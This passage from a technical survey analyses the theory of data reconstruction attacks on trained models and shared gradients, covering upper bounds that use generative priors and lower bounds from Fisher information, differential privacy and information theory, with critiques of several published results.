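The attacker's choice x̂ explains it at least as well. F(x̂) and F(x̄) therefore both lie within Lε + ‖η‖ of y, and within twice that distance of each other. Dividing by γ turns this into a distance between x̂ and x̄, and adding the distance ε from x̄ to x gives

$$\|\hat x-x\|\ \le\ \Big(1+\frac{2L}{\gamma}\Big)\varepsilon+\frac{2\|\eta\|}{\gamma}.$$

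With L = 1, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and ‖η‖ = 0.02, the bound is 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.58, and most of it comes from coverage error. Removing the noise would lower the bound to 0.50, while halving the coverage error would lower it to 0.33. Since γ can't exceed L, the factor multiplying ε is always at least 3. If the search for z stops at a fit that is worse than the best one by τ, the bound grows by τ/γ.

No one can tighten the bound without further assumptions. Suppose records are single numbers and the generator has only two outputs, 0 and −0.48. Let F(x) = x for x ≥ 0 and F(x) = −x/2 for x < 0, which gives L = 1 and γ = 0.5. If the private record is 0.1 and the noise is 0.02, the attacker sees 0.12. F maps the two outputs to 0 and 0.24, which are equally far from 0.12. An attacker who picks −0.48 has an error of 0.58, which equals the bound.

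### What the attacker gains from a generator

If F separated all possible records by γ, not just the generator's outputs, the attacker could search over every possible image. The coverage error would then be zero and the bound would be 2‖η‖/γ, or 0.08 in the example. *Deciphering the Interplay between Attack and Protection Complexity in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025) assumes this through a "bi-Lipschitz" condition, under which the distance between two datasets is at least c_a times and at most c_b times the distance between their gradients. In the notation above, L = 1/c_a and γ = 1/c_b. The bound on privacy leakage in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) also relies on a bi-Lipschitz condition.

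This is a strong condition. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim et al., 2021) cites a finding by Zhu and Blaschko that even large models have "twin data", different inputs with the same gradient. For such a model, γ is zero over all inputs. A generator can help if it excludes one of the twins from the search. In the example, searching all inputs gives a bound of 0.04/γ₀, where γ₀ is the separation over all inputs. The generator therefore gives a better guarantee only if γ₀ is below about 0.07.

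Liu and colleagues mention a simple case in which prior knowledge is essential. For a linear network with squared loss, the gradient reveals only the sum of the records in a batch. Suppose two records in the plane add up to (1, 0.58). Infinitely many pairs have this sum, but if both records lie on the parabola (z, z²), they must have z = 0.3 and z = 0.7. Knowing the generator therefore makes the records recoverable, though not always stably. If both records have z = 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the second coordinate of the sum moves the solutions to 0.43 and 0.57, because γ approaches zero as the two records approach each other.

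Reducing the generator's range tends to raise both γ and ε. Suppose the attacker sees a shared feature map from the first section, F(x) = h(x) = a, which keeps the width of a face and discards the brightness of the background. A generator that can produce every background has ε = 0 but also γ = 0, so the bound is infinite. A generator that produces only black backgrounds has γ = 1, but its coverage error for the photograph (0.4, 0.9) is 0.9. This gives a bound of 2.7, which is larger than the distance between any two photographs in this example.

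Invertible generators, such as the Glow model that Asim and colleagues tested, are an extreme case because their range includes every image. γ therefore equals its value over all inputs, and nothing the generator has learned improves the basic bound.

### The theorem for random linear measurements

For one family of forward maps, γ need not be an assumption. Bora and colleagues consider F(x) = Ax, where A is a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with m rows, fewer than the d coordinates of x. Their key lemma has the same structure as the basic bound with L = 2:

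$$\|\hat x-x\|\ \le\ \Big(1+\frac4\gamma\Big)\varepsilon+\frac{2\|\eta\|+\tau+\delta}{\gamma}.$$

Here δ is a small slack in the separation condition, which only requires ‖A(u − v)‖ ≥ γ‖u − v‖ − δ.

Most of the work is in showing that a random matrix separates the generator's outputs. If the generator is a neural network with q layers and piecewise linear units, its range consists of flat pieces of dimension at most k. There may be an enormous number of pieces, up to about c^{kq} for layers of width c. But a random matrix nearly preserves distances on a single piece with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in m, so m only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of pieces. For the usual networks, about kq log d measurements are enough, up to a constant, and with high probability

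$$\|\hat x-x\|\ \le\ 6\varepsilon+3\|\eta\|+2\tau.$$

A second theorem covers any generator with a Lipschitz constant L_G. It requires about k log(L_G r/δ) measurements for latent vectors of length at most r, and adds 2δ to the error bound.

The randomness of A also allows a smaller L. For 12,288 pixel values and 500 measurements, A stretches some directions about sixfold. But A is independent of x, so the direction from x to its nearest output is very unlikely to be one of these, and L = 2 is enough. An attacker who observes a gradient has no such guarantee, because training determines F. With L = 6 and γ = 0.8, the factor in front of ε would be 16 instead of 6.

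Experiments by Bora and colleagues show that the theorem's bound is loose. On handwritten digits, the coverage error was 0.005 in squared error per pixel, or a distance of 1.98 for a whole image. With noise of length 0.1 and a perfect search, the theorem allows an attack error of about 12.2, or 0.19 per pixel after squaring. An entirely black image would have a smaller error, roughly 0.13 per pixel, because about 13% of the pixels in an average digit are white. In the experiment, 100 measurements gave an error of only 0.009. For faces, 500 measurements gave 0.028, compared with a coverage error of 0.020. As distances, these errors are about 1.3 and 1.2 times the coverage error, whereas the theorem allows about six times.

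The experiments also show that the generator's coverage limits how low the error can go. On the digits, the generator's reconstructions stopped improving after 100 measurements. Lasso, a classical method that assumes only that most pixels are black, did better than the generator, but only with more than 500 measurements of the 784-pixel images.

### The lemmas for gradients

Jeon and colleagues come closer to a real attack because their F is the gradient of a neural network. They prove that if the coverage error at x is at most ε, the attack error is at most some δ(ε), which goes to zero as ε does. Their first lemma assumes that the mismatch between gradients is a continuous function of the candidate image, that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and that only the true image has the smallest mismatch. As ε shrinks, the mismatch of the output nearest to x approaches this minimum, and the mismatch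 of the attacker's choice is no larger. Because the minimum is unique and the set of images is bounded, an image with a nearly minimal mismatch must be close to x. Their second lemma proves that the mismatch is continuous when it is measured by Euclidean distance and the network's activation and loss functions have continuous derivatives.

The lemmas give no rate, so δ(ε) may be far larger than ε. For example, let F(x) = x for x ≥ 0 and F(x) = x³ for x < 0, let the private record be 0, and let the generator's outputs be 0.001 and −0.1. The premises hold, up to a shift of the scale, and F maps both outputs to values 0.001 away from the observation, F(0) = 0. An attacker who picks the second output has an error of 0.1, which is 100 times the coverage error. A positive γ rules out such cases, but Jeon and colleagues do not assume that γ is positive.

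Their experiments also depart from the premises. They use ResNet-18, an image classifier whose units have a kink where the derivative jumps, and they compare gradients by angle instead of distance. They also reconstruct four images at a time, so the minimum can't be unique, because swapping two images leaves the gradient unchanged. Measuring the error after the best reordering, as Liu and colleagues do, could fix this. Noise would break the premises too, because the true image might no longer fit the observation best.

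When the generator was trained on ImageNet and the private images also came from ImageNet, the typical pixel error was about 19% of the full range of pixel values, compared with 20% without a generator. Measures of visual similarity improved more. Adjusting the generator's weights to each observation after finding z lowered the pixel error to about 17%. In the basic bound, this adjustment enlarges the generator's range and so reduces ε, but γ then has to hold on the larger range.

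### Carrying the coverage error to the private data

None of these bounds depends on where the generator came from. They all contain ε, the coverage error at the private record. The attacker can measure coverage error only on auxiliary data, and the common-representation assumption is used to extend that measurement to the private data.

It can't do so alone, as the parabola example of the previous section showed. The auxiliary data must also reach the latent values that occur in the private data. One way to state this is to assume that no kind of record is more than K times as frequent in the private data as in the auxiliary data. Writing c(x) for the coverage error at x, we then have

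$$\mathbb E_{\text{private}}\big[c(x)^2\big]\ \le\ K\,\mathbb E_{\text{auxiliary}}\big[c(x)^2\big].$$

If the root-mean-square coverage error is 0.05 on the auxiliary data and K = 4, this error is at most 0.1 on the private data. With the same L, γ and noise as before, the average attack error is then at most 0.58.

The shared generator makes a finite K plausible. If both datasets come from the same one-to-one G, comparing how often images occur reduces to comparing how often values of a few factors, such as beards or head positions, occur. If they come from different generators, the private images may have features that no auxiliary image could have, and then no finite K exists.

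For linear generators, covariance dominance can replace the bound on K. For data with mean zero, the average squared coverage error of a subspace is the variance of the data outside it. So if the auxiliary data have at least c times the variance of the private data in every direction, the private coverage error is at most 1/√c times the auxiliary one. With c = 0.25, the bound is twice the auxiliary error, the same as with K = 4, and the two datasets don't need to overlap. Du and colleagues used this condition to carry over prediction errors. Their other condition, task diversity, has no counterpart here because coverage doesn't involve labels.

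Each of these steps is elementary, but their combination with the basic bound is a deduction made here, not a published attack theorem. It needs all of the following premises:

| Premise | What it provides | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary and private data come from one generator | makes a finite K plausible | assumed |
| Private records are at most K times as frequent as in the auxiliary data, or covariance dominance holds for a linear generator | carries the coverage error over | assumed |
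| The learned generator covers unseen auxiliary data | a small error to carry over | measurable, as Bora and colleagues did on test images |
| F reacts to the gap between x and the nearest output by at most a factor L | limits the effect of poor coverage | proved for random linear measurements |
| F separates the generator's outputs by at least a factor γ | excludes look-alikes | proved for random linear measurements, assumed for gradients |
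| The attacker knows F, and the noise is small | makes a good fit informative | depends on the setting |
| The search finds nearly the best z | a small τ | supported by experiments, not proved |

The guarantee also holds only on average over private records. If the root-mean-square coverage error is 0.1, up to a quarter of the records can have an error of 0.2 or more, and records with rare features are the most likely to have errors this large.

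Attack papers usually leave the first two premises informal. For example, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes the set of images that the attacker's generator can produce as "hopefully similar" to the set on which the private data lie.

### Do any attack theorems invoke the assumption by name?

No published reconstruction bound seems to use the theorems of Du and colleagues or Tripuraneni and colleagues to connect auxiliary and private data. Those theorems would not be enough to bound reconstruction error, because they bound only errors in predicted labels.

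The closest use is in the work of Thaker and colleagues, though their attack tests whether a record was in the training set and doesn't reconstruct anything. They assume a shared linear representation and use the attack to prove that private regression on public features can't be too accurate. The attack gives every record a score that depends on how the released coefficients differ from the true ones. The score averages zero for records outside the training set. Accurate coefficients would make the training records' total score high, which differential privacy doesn't allow.

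*Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) also concerns membership, but of whole tasks, such as one customer of the photo app. The shared representation leaks this membership. In a simplified version of the problem, one part of the attacker's success comes from knowing actual training examples and another from knowing only what the task's data look like. With 256 tasks of 8 examples each in 256 dimensions, the coefficients of the corresponding variance terms are 1/8 and 1, so an attacker may detect a task without having any of its training examples.

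*Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2026) provides part of what an attack bound would need for generators that can output everything. It shows that if the learned prior is close to the true one in Wasserstein distance, and the distributions have light enough tails, then the posteriors (the distributions of possible records given the observation) are close on average. The analysis assumes that the prior is learned from samples of the true prior. If it were learned from auxiliary data instead, the triangle inequality would add the distance between the auxiliary and private distributions to the prior's error. If both distributions come from the same Lipschitz generator, that distance is at most L_G times the distance between their latent distributions. This extension is again a deduction, and it requires the two datasets to match approximately, which is a stronger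 condition than coverage.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, try to avoid the assumption by allowing a diffusion model trained on an arbitrary dataset. Earlier attacks with generative models, they point out, need the generator's training data to resemble the private images. At each step, their method replaces an average over possible clean images with the average image. Their theorem, titled "Upper Bound of the Reconstruction Error", bounds the resulting error in the gradient rather than the reconstruction error. If a diffusion model trained only on cats assigned all probability to one particular cat for every noisy input, this gradient error would be zero, however little the cat resembled the private photograph. The theorem therefore can't show that the choice of training data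 is harmless.

### Upper bounds without prior knowledge of the data

Other theorists avoid ε altogether by using more of the structure of F. Liu and colleagues restate a bound from *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (2022) for networks with one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x),$$

where m is now the number of hidden units, d is the number of coordinates of a record and σ is the activation function. For a batch of B records, a particular attack has an error of at most order

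$$B\sqrt{\frac dm},$$

up to logarithms. The error is the root-mean-square distance between true and recovered records after the best reordering.

The result depends on random weights. Each hidden unit combines the coordinates of the records with its own random weights, so its part of the gradient is one random measurement of the batch. Averaging these measurements over many units gives an estimate of the batch's third moments, which are averages of products of three coordinates. The third moments determine the individual records as long as no record is a weighted sum of the others. With m hidden units, the sampling error falls like 1/√m.

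The records have length 1, so a guess of zero has an error of 1, and the bound is informative only if m exceeds about B²d. Colour images with 32 × 32 pixels have d = 3072. With m = 100,000 hidden units, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 0.35 for two images (B = 2) and 0.70 for four.

The attacker also has to know the weights, which must be independent Gaussian numbers. The formal version assumes that the labels are ±1, the loss is the squared error, certain averages of the activation function's derivatives are nonzero, and B is at most about d^{1/4}, or 7 in this example. The bound also contains the factor 1/π², where π is the smallest singular value of the matrix of records. This factor can be large when images are similar. If the cosine of the angle between two images is 0.9, π² is 0.1 and the bound is ten times as large as for orthogonal images. The formal statement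 leaves out the factor B, but B appears in one of the lemmas behind it, so the version with B is safer to use.

The same analysis covers several defences. Neither clipping the gradient to a maximum length nor combining two training steps changes the bound. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₀ replaces B with B + σ₀. Randomly switching off half the hidden units has the same effect as halving m, which raises the bound by about 41%. Pruning sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. Liu and colleagues have no upper bound for it because the weights of the remaining units are no longer Gaussian.

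Liu and colleagues tested the theory on the features that enter the last layers of a ResNet-18. Without a defence, the error rose only from 0.171 for a batch of one image to 0.175 for a batch of eight. They regard this as matching the theory because the error increases with the batch size B. The result is consistent with an upper bound, but it is weak evidence that the error grows in proportion to B.

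The bound by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretically Understanding Data Reconstruction Leakage in Federated Learning*, puts the Lipschitz constant in a different place. In the preprint, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Understanding Data Reconstruction Leakage in Federated Learning from a Theoretical Perspective*, an attack is a function R that turns the model's weights w_t in training round t into a reconstruction. If R has Lipschitz constant L_R and w* is the optimal model, then

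$$\mathbb E\|x-R(w_t)\|^2\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb E\|x-R(w^*)\|^2+\frac{C\,L_R^2}{t+t_0},$$

where C and t₀ depend on the training process. The theorem requires convex training losses, among other conditions, which excludes ordinary deep networks.

No data prior appears in this bound, but the first term on the right is the attack's own error on the final model. The theorem doesn't limit that term, so someone has to measure it by running the attack on known data. The conclusion that a smaller L_R indicates a stronger attacker doesn't always hold, because an attack that always returns the same grey square has L_R = 0 but is useless, with all of its error in the first term. Computing L_R exactly is intractable in general. The preprint bounds it by multiplying the largest stretch factors of successive attack steps, and 100 steps with a factor of 1.05 each give a bound of about 131.

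*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) also assumes Lipschitz reconstruction functions, but its upper bound on reconstruction error grows as training proceeds, whereas the preprint's bound shrinks. The two results are compatible because they are only upper bounds and rest on different premises. Neither bound alone shows whether an early or a late gradient reveals more.

### Does the latent dimension replace the data dimension?

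If private records have only k underlying factors, √(d/m) might become √(k/m). Bora and colleagues proved a similar result for random linear measurements, where the number of measurements needed grows with k and only logarithmically with d. But their theorem applies to a given generator that covers x, not to one learned from another dataset.

For gradients, nobody seems to have published such a result. In a talk on these bounds, Lei, Wang and colleagues, in *Theoretical Bounds of Data Reconstruction Error and Induced Optimal Defenses*, state that their analysis takes the worst case over the data and uses no prior information. They list the effect of prior knowledge among the questions for future work. (The next section covers lower bounds, including those in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (2026) for an attacker who knows the distribution of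 the data.)

For a linear generator with zero coverage error, the replacement follows from the existing theorem in a few lines, though this too is a deduction and not a published result. Let x = Uz, where U has k perpendicular columns of length 1 and the attacker knows U. Each hidden unit then computes

$$w_j^\top x=(U^\top w_j)^\top z.$$

The vectors Uᵀw_j are still independent Gaussian vectors, but with k entries, and z has the same norm as x. The attacker therefore faces the same problem in k dimensions, and the bound becomes B√(k/m). For two images with k = 100 and 100,000 hidden units, the bound falls from 0.35 to about 0.06. Without the generator, the same guarantee would require about 3 million hidden units. However, the theorem's limit on the batch size B tightens to about k^{1/4}, or 3 images in this example.

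This argument fails for a curved generator, because the response of a hidden unit is then no longer a Gaussian weighted sum of the latent factors. One could return to the basic bound, but would then have to prove that the gradient separates the generator's outputs by some positive γ. The argument also doesn't allow for coverage error. If part of a private record lies outside the subspace, every hidden unit also responds to that part, and the existing theorem doesn't bound the resulting error.

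Even a complete theorem would not always give a better bound with the generator than without it. An attacker restricted to the generator's range can't reduce the error below ε, while the bound without a generator, B√(d/m), falls towards zero as the network gets wider. With ε = 0.1 and two images of 3072 values each, that bound drops below ε at about 1.2 million hidden units, and beyond that width it is tighter than any bound for an attack confined to this generator.

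## If the assumption fails, are the data safe?

Suppose an attacker has trained a generator on celebrity portraits, but the private records are X-rays. The two datasets share no generator that the attacker could have learned, so the coverage error is large. This makes the upper bound from the previous section useless, but it doesn't mean the X-rays are safe.

An upper bound on attack error shows that at least one attack succeeds if the premises hold. If a premise fails, the bound no longer proves this, but the same attack may still work and another may work better. The attacker might find a generator trained on other X-rays, or might not need one, since the bound for wide networks with random weights involves no generator. In the earlier example, nobody could compute the upper bound of 0.58 without knowing the coverage error, but the best attack could still have an error of 0.01.

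Only a lower bound on attack error can show that the data are safe. Such a bound means that every attack in a stated class has at least a certain error, whatever generator the attacker uses. It has to come from how much information is missing from the observation and how much the records vary, and it does not cover attacks outside the class.

### The Cramér–Rao argument

Let x be one private number and o the attacker's observation, for instance x plus noise. The classical lower bound covers unbiased attacks, whose reconstruction x̂ equals x on average over the noise, whatever x is. If x rises slightly, the average reconstruction must rise by the same amount. The attack itself stays the same, so the rise can only come from a change in how likely each observation is. Let s be the derivative of log p(o | x) with respect to x, which measures that change. The average of (x̂ − x)s must then be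 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this average is at most the average of (x̂ − x)² times the average of s², so

$$\mathbb E(\hat x-x)^2\ \ge\ \frac1{I(x)},\qquad I(x)=\mathbb E[s^2].$$

I(x), the Fisher information, equals F′(x)²/σ² if the observation is F(x) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². With σ = 0.1, the squared error is at least 0.01 if F has slope 1, and at least 0.04 if F has slope 1/2. For a record with d coordinates, I(x) is a matrix, and the squared error per coordinate is at least d/Tr I(x), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

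*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* treats a trained model as the observation. In one example, the model classifies handwritten zeros and ones, its weights have Gaussian noise added, and the attacker knows every training image but one. The Cramér–Rao lower bound on the squared error per pixel is above 1 for every image, and the paper concludes that all the images are safe. But pixels lie between 0 and 1. Bourne and Allison (2026) point out in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* that an attacker who ignores the model and guesses 0.5 for every pixel has a squared error of at most 0.25 per pixel.

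This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a constant guess is biased. Real attackers are biased too, since anyone who knows what faces look like will pull the reconstruction towards a plausible face. The paper's full theorem accounts for this by adding the squared bias to a variance term, which shrinks as the reconstruction becomes less sensitive to the record. But calculating this bound requires knowing the attack's bias and sensitivity. When the paper tested the unbiased bound against a strong attack, the error on some images fell below the bound, which the paper suggests was due to bias.

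### Bounds from Rényi differential privacy

The same paper derives a second bound from differential privacy. Let P and Q be the distributions of the trained model for two datasets that differ in one record. Training is (2, ε)-Rényi differentially private if

$$\log\mathbb E_Q\big[(P/Q)^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

for every such pair. Now take two possible values of the private record, a distance Δ apart. The average answers of an unbiased attack must differ by Δ, although the two values lead to nearly the same distribution of models. This is possible only if the answers vary widely, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives a variance of at least Δ²/(e^ε − 1). If the record is a number from an interval of length M, some other value is always at least M/2 away, so

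$$\mathbb E(\hat x-x)^2\ \ge\ \frac{M^2}{4(e^{\varepsilon}-1)}.$$

For ages between 0 and 100 and ε = 2, the bound on mean squared error is 391, which corresponds to a typical error of about 20 years. The paper notes that such a guarantee can be useful even when ε is too large to hide whether someone was in the training set.

However, the formula has the same weakness as the Cramér–Rao bound. It includes the range of possible ages but not how common each age is. At ε = 0.1 it gives a typical error of 154 years, but an attacker who always answers 50 is never off by more than 50. If the records belong to students aged 18 to 22, an attacker who always answers 20 is never off by more than 2, whatever ε is.

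### Attackers who know the distribution

The remedy is to average over records as well as noise. Let π be the density of the private records, which the attacker may know. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument still works if the derivative of log π(x)p(o | x) replaces s, and under mild conditions on π it no longer requires the attack to be unbiased. The result is the van Trees inequality, a Bayesian form of the Cramér–Rao bound. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, use it to show that every attack satisfies

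$$\frac1d\,\mathbb E\|\hat x-x\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{d}{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Tr}\,I(x)]+\mathrm{Tr}\,S},\qquad S=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)^\top\big].$$

The matrix S measures how sharply the density of the data changes, and therefore how much the attacker can infer before observing anything. For Gaussian data with variance τ² in each coordinate, Tr S/d is 1/τ². With τ = 0.05 and observation noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate, the bound is 1/(100 + 400) = 0.002. Guessing the mean gives a mean squared error of 0.0025, and an attacker who combines the observation and the mean optimally reaches exactly 0.002. The Cramér–Rao value, 0.01, is five times this error. Maeng and colleagues found the same pattern on synthetic Gaussian data, where the error of an attack that used the prior fell below the Cramér–Rao bound but not below the new one.

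The guarantee holds only on average over the population. No bound of this kind can hold for each record separately, because for any given record there is an attack that always outputs that record.

In *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024) use the Bayesian bound to decide where to add noise to a gradient. They choose the noise that minimizes E[Tr I(x)] for a given disturbance to training. The variance of this noise in each gradient entry is proportional to the entry's sensitivity to the data divided by its typical size. In experiments on handwritten digits, it protected against one standard attack about as well as noise of the same scale with equal variance in every entry, and the network learned faster.

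Chen and colleagues' numerical guarantee is less reliable than their noise design. To simplify the bound, they replace S by a single eigenvalue, which their proof takes to be the smallest, but the inequality requires the largest. Suppose a record has two independent Gaussian coordinates with variances 1 and 0.01, and the attacker sees each with noise of variance 1. The best attack has a total squared error of 0.51. The formula gives 1.0 with the smallest eigenvalue, nearly twice what the attacker can achieve. With the largest, it gives 0.02, which is valid but weak. This error doesn't affect the choice of noise, which depends only on Tr I(x). In practice, however, they compute the noise levels from the private images themselves, and the theorem doesn't account for what those levels may reveal.

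### When many training sets fit the same network

The bounds so far all require noise, because without it the Fisher information is infinite and the bounds fall to zero. Refael and colleagues study attacks on trained networks without added noise and find that the attacker faces a different obstacle.

Long training drives a network's weights towards a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example nearest the decision boundary, and these attacks try to solve the resulting equations. Refael and colleagues build false solutions by splitting points. They replace a training point x with x + αν and x − βν, where ν is some direction, and choose the weights of the two new points so that the sum stays the same. This is possible because each unit in their two-layer networks responds linearly to the input while the unit is switched on. The only condition is that the new points switch on the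 same units as x and get the same label. Merging two points into a weighted average works in a similar way.

If the training data don't span the whole input space, some direction ν is perpendicular to all of them. The units' weights are sums of training points, so no unit responds to movement along ν. This means α and β can be arbitrarily large, so some false training sets lie arbitrarily far from the real one. The points in these sets are exactly as close to the decision boundary as the real points, so knowing that margin doesn't help the attacker. Another theorem covers data that are nearly flat in some direction. The flatter the data are, the further apart the split points can be.

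The photographs with black backgrounds are a simple case. Splitting (0.4, 0) along the brightness axis gives, for example, (0.4, 5) and (0.4, −5), which satisfy the attacker's equations equally well. But every split along this axis gives one of the two points a negative brightness, which is impossible. An attacker who knows the range of valid pixel values can rule out all of these splits.

The experiments vary this knowledge. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, then started the attack from candidate points on spheres of various radii. All the runs satisfied the equations about equally well, with final objective values between 330 and 332, but the further the starting radius was from 1, the further the reconstructions were from the training data. They also added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR training images. With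 a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions still had vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 the attack failed entirely. The reconstructions resembled averages of several training images, as expected from the merging argument.

A good generator supplies the knowledge that these attackers lacked. The theorem shows that the separation constant γ from the previous section is zero over all inputs, and a generator can raise it by excluding false solutions. If the generator is linear and its range is exactly the span of the training data, every split along a direction perpendicular to that span leaves the range, so the generator excludes the false training sets that rely on such splits. Splits and merges within the range remain possible. A nonlinear generator might exclude many of those too, because a weighted average of two faces seldom looks like a face, but no one seems to have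 proved how many.

Refael and colleagues suggest adding a secret constant to the training data as a defence. An attacker with a generator might get around this by searching for the constant along with the latent vectors, since one constant for all pixels adds only one unknown number. Refael and colleagues say that their defences do not provably prevent reconstruction, because an attacker might infer the domain of the data from the model. Their theorem's lower bound holds only for attackers who have nothing but the equations.

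### Information that the release discards

*Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* gives a lower bound that can stay positive without noise and that holds for attackers who know the data distribution. It concerns encoders, which turn a record into a short list of numbers for a server to use. Instead of adding up the information in all directions and then inverting the sum, it inverts the whole matrix:

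$$\frac1d\,\mathbb E\|\hat x-x\|^2\ \ge\ \frac1d\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\big(\mathbb E[I(x)]+S\big)^{-1}\Big).$$

The two bounds differ for the shared feature map h(x) = a from the first section, which keeps the width of a face, a, and discards the background, b. Let a and b be independent Gaussians with variance 1, and add noise with variance 0.0001 to the output. Maeng and colleagues' bound is 2/(10,000 + 2), or 0.0002. The new bound is (1/10,001 + 1)/2, or about 0.50, because the attacker learns a almost exactly and b not at all. Without noise, the older bound falls to zero while the new one remains 0.50. A feature map that serves many tasks can therefore protect whatever it discards, provided the attacker can't guess it.

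Computing the bound requires S, which depends on the score of the data, the quantity that diffusion models learn. The paper calculates the score from the noise predictions of public diffusion models for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whereas Maeng and colleagues trained their own network to estimate it. With the new estimate of S, the error of every attack in the main experiments stayed above the bound, though often far above it for deep encoders.

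### Counting bits

Information theory offers another route to a bound for every attack. Training reveals at most R bits about a record, and a reconstruction can't contain more information about the record than the attacker has. Describing a varied record accurately takes many bits, so a small R forces a large error. If the record has d coordinates and differential entropy h, a measure in bits of how spread out its distribution is, then

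$$\mathbb E\|\hat x-x\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{d}{2\pi e}\,2^{2(h-R)/d}.$$

For 100 independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1 and R = 50, the right side is 50, half the error of an attacker who always guesses the mean.

*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) combines a bound of this type with zero-concentrated differential privacy, which limits the Rényi divergence of every order α to ρα, so R is at most about 1.44ρ bits. For a Gaussian record with 3072 independent coordinates of equal variance, an attack would leave at least 82% of the variance unexplained at ρ = 307 and at least 14% at ρ = 3072. The bound holds for any attack and any training method with this privacy guarantee.

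Bourne and Allison apply the idea to DP-SGD, the usual way to train networks with differential privacy. DP-SGD limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise. They calculate R before training, from the noise level and how often training uses each record. They assume the attacker knows the population distribution and every other training record, and sees every intermediate version of the model. On CelebA at ε = 16, usually considered weak privacy, every attack's root-mean-square pixel error is on average at least 51% of that of the best blind guess. When they measured error by LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a neural network, the figure was 59%. The classifier's accuracy was 96.1%, one percentage point lower than a network trained without privacy.

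The bound is probably well below what real attacks achieve. To estimate the entropy of images, Bourne and Allison divide each image into small blocks and assume that all R bits could be about any one of them. They estimate that this step alone lowers the guaranteed percentage by 10 to 33 points.

A few bits can still reveal a lot about a record if the records vary little. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds* notes that the label of a handwritten digit carries only 3.3 bits, yet the average image of all digits with that label often closely resembles the original. Any encoder useful for reading digits must preserve those bits.

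### When the data owner gets the prior wrong

Every bound for attackers with prior knowledge depends on how much knowledge the data owner assumes they have. Suppose the owner releases a without noise, and b is a plus a small random deviation with variance 0.01, perhaps because the photographer adjusts the light to the face. If the owner measures the variances of a and b but overlooks the link between them, they calculate a lower bound on the attacker's squared error of about 0.5 per coordinate. An attacker who knows the link reconstructs b from a with a squared error of 0.01, or 0.005 per coordinate, so the owner's bound is about 100 times too high.

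An attacker could learn such a link from auxiliary data that share a generator with the private data. The common-representation assumption matters for lower bounds too, because it determines how much an attacker can know in advance. An owner who rejects the assumption and underestimates what the attacker knows will get a guarantee that overstates the protection.

Maeng and colleagues warn that an estimate of S from real images can understate the attacker's knowledge and make the bound incorrect, and they recommend treating it as a guideline. If a short latent vector determines every image, the images lie on a low-dimensional surface and have no smooth density, so Maeng and colleagues first add Gaussian noise to them. Their bound held on CIFAR-10 with noise of standard deviation 0.25, but with 0.01 an attack achieved a smaller error than the bound allows. They suspect that the score estimate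 fails when data lie close to a low-dimensional surface. The generative form of the assumption describes such data, so the estimate may be least reliable where a generator helps the attacker most.

*Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* includes a check for such errors. In every direction, S must be at least as large as the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. An estimate below that limit implies that the attacker knows less than the covariance alone reveals. The diffusion-model estimate still violated the limit, though less often and by less than the older method's. Even an estimate that passes the check can be too small.

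Another weakness of the noise-free bound is that it depends on which directions the encoder discards. Eigenvalues estimated from a sample of images are rarely exactly zero, so the paper counts a direction as discarded if its eigenvalue is below a chosen fraction of the largest. The bounds held in all the tests with a fraction of 0.0001, but with 0.01 they exceeded the error of actual attacks. A fraction of zero is safe but gives very loose bounds.

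Bourne and Allison guard against sampling error by using a lower confidence limit for the entropy, which is too high at most 5% of the time. This limit doesn't protect against a sample from the wrong population. If the reference images have twice the standard deviation of the private ones in every direction, the guaranteed squared error is four times too high. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who knows something about the particular person, such as their appearance in an earlier photograph.

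The opposite mistake is to assume that the attacker knows too much. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser et al., 2024) compares two existing bounds for DP-SGD with an attack that uses a diffusion model to remove the privacy noise from an image. One bound assumes that the attacker has no prior knowledge, and the other assumes that the attacker has a list of candidates that includes the true record. Neither bound predicted the attack's success well, because that success depended strongly on how much the diffusion model's training images differed from the private ones.

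## Do reconstruction attacks carry over between datasets in practice?

In 2022 it seemed that the attacker's auxiliary data hardly had to match the private data. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. The attacker knows the training procedure, the classifier's initial weights and every training image except one. To find out how the missing image affects the final weights, the attacker trains thousands of classifiers, each on the known images plus a different substitute for the missing one. Another network, the reconstructor, learns from these examples to infer the substitute from the weights.

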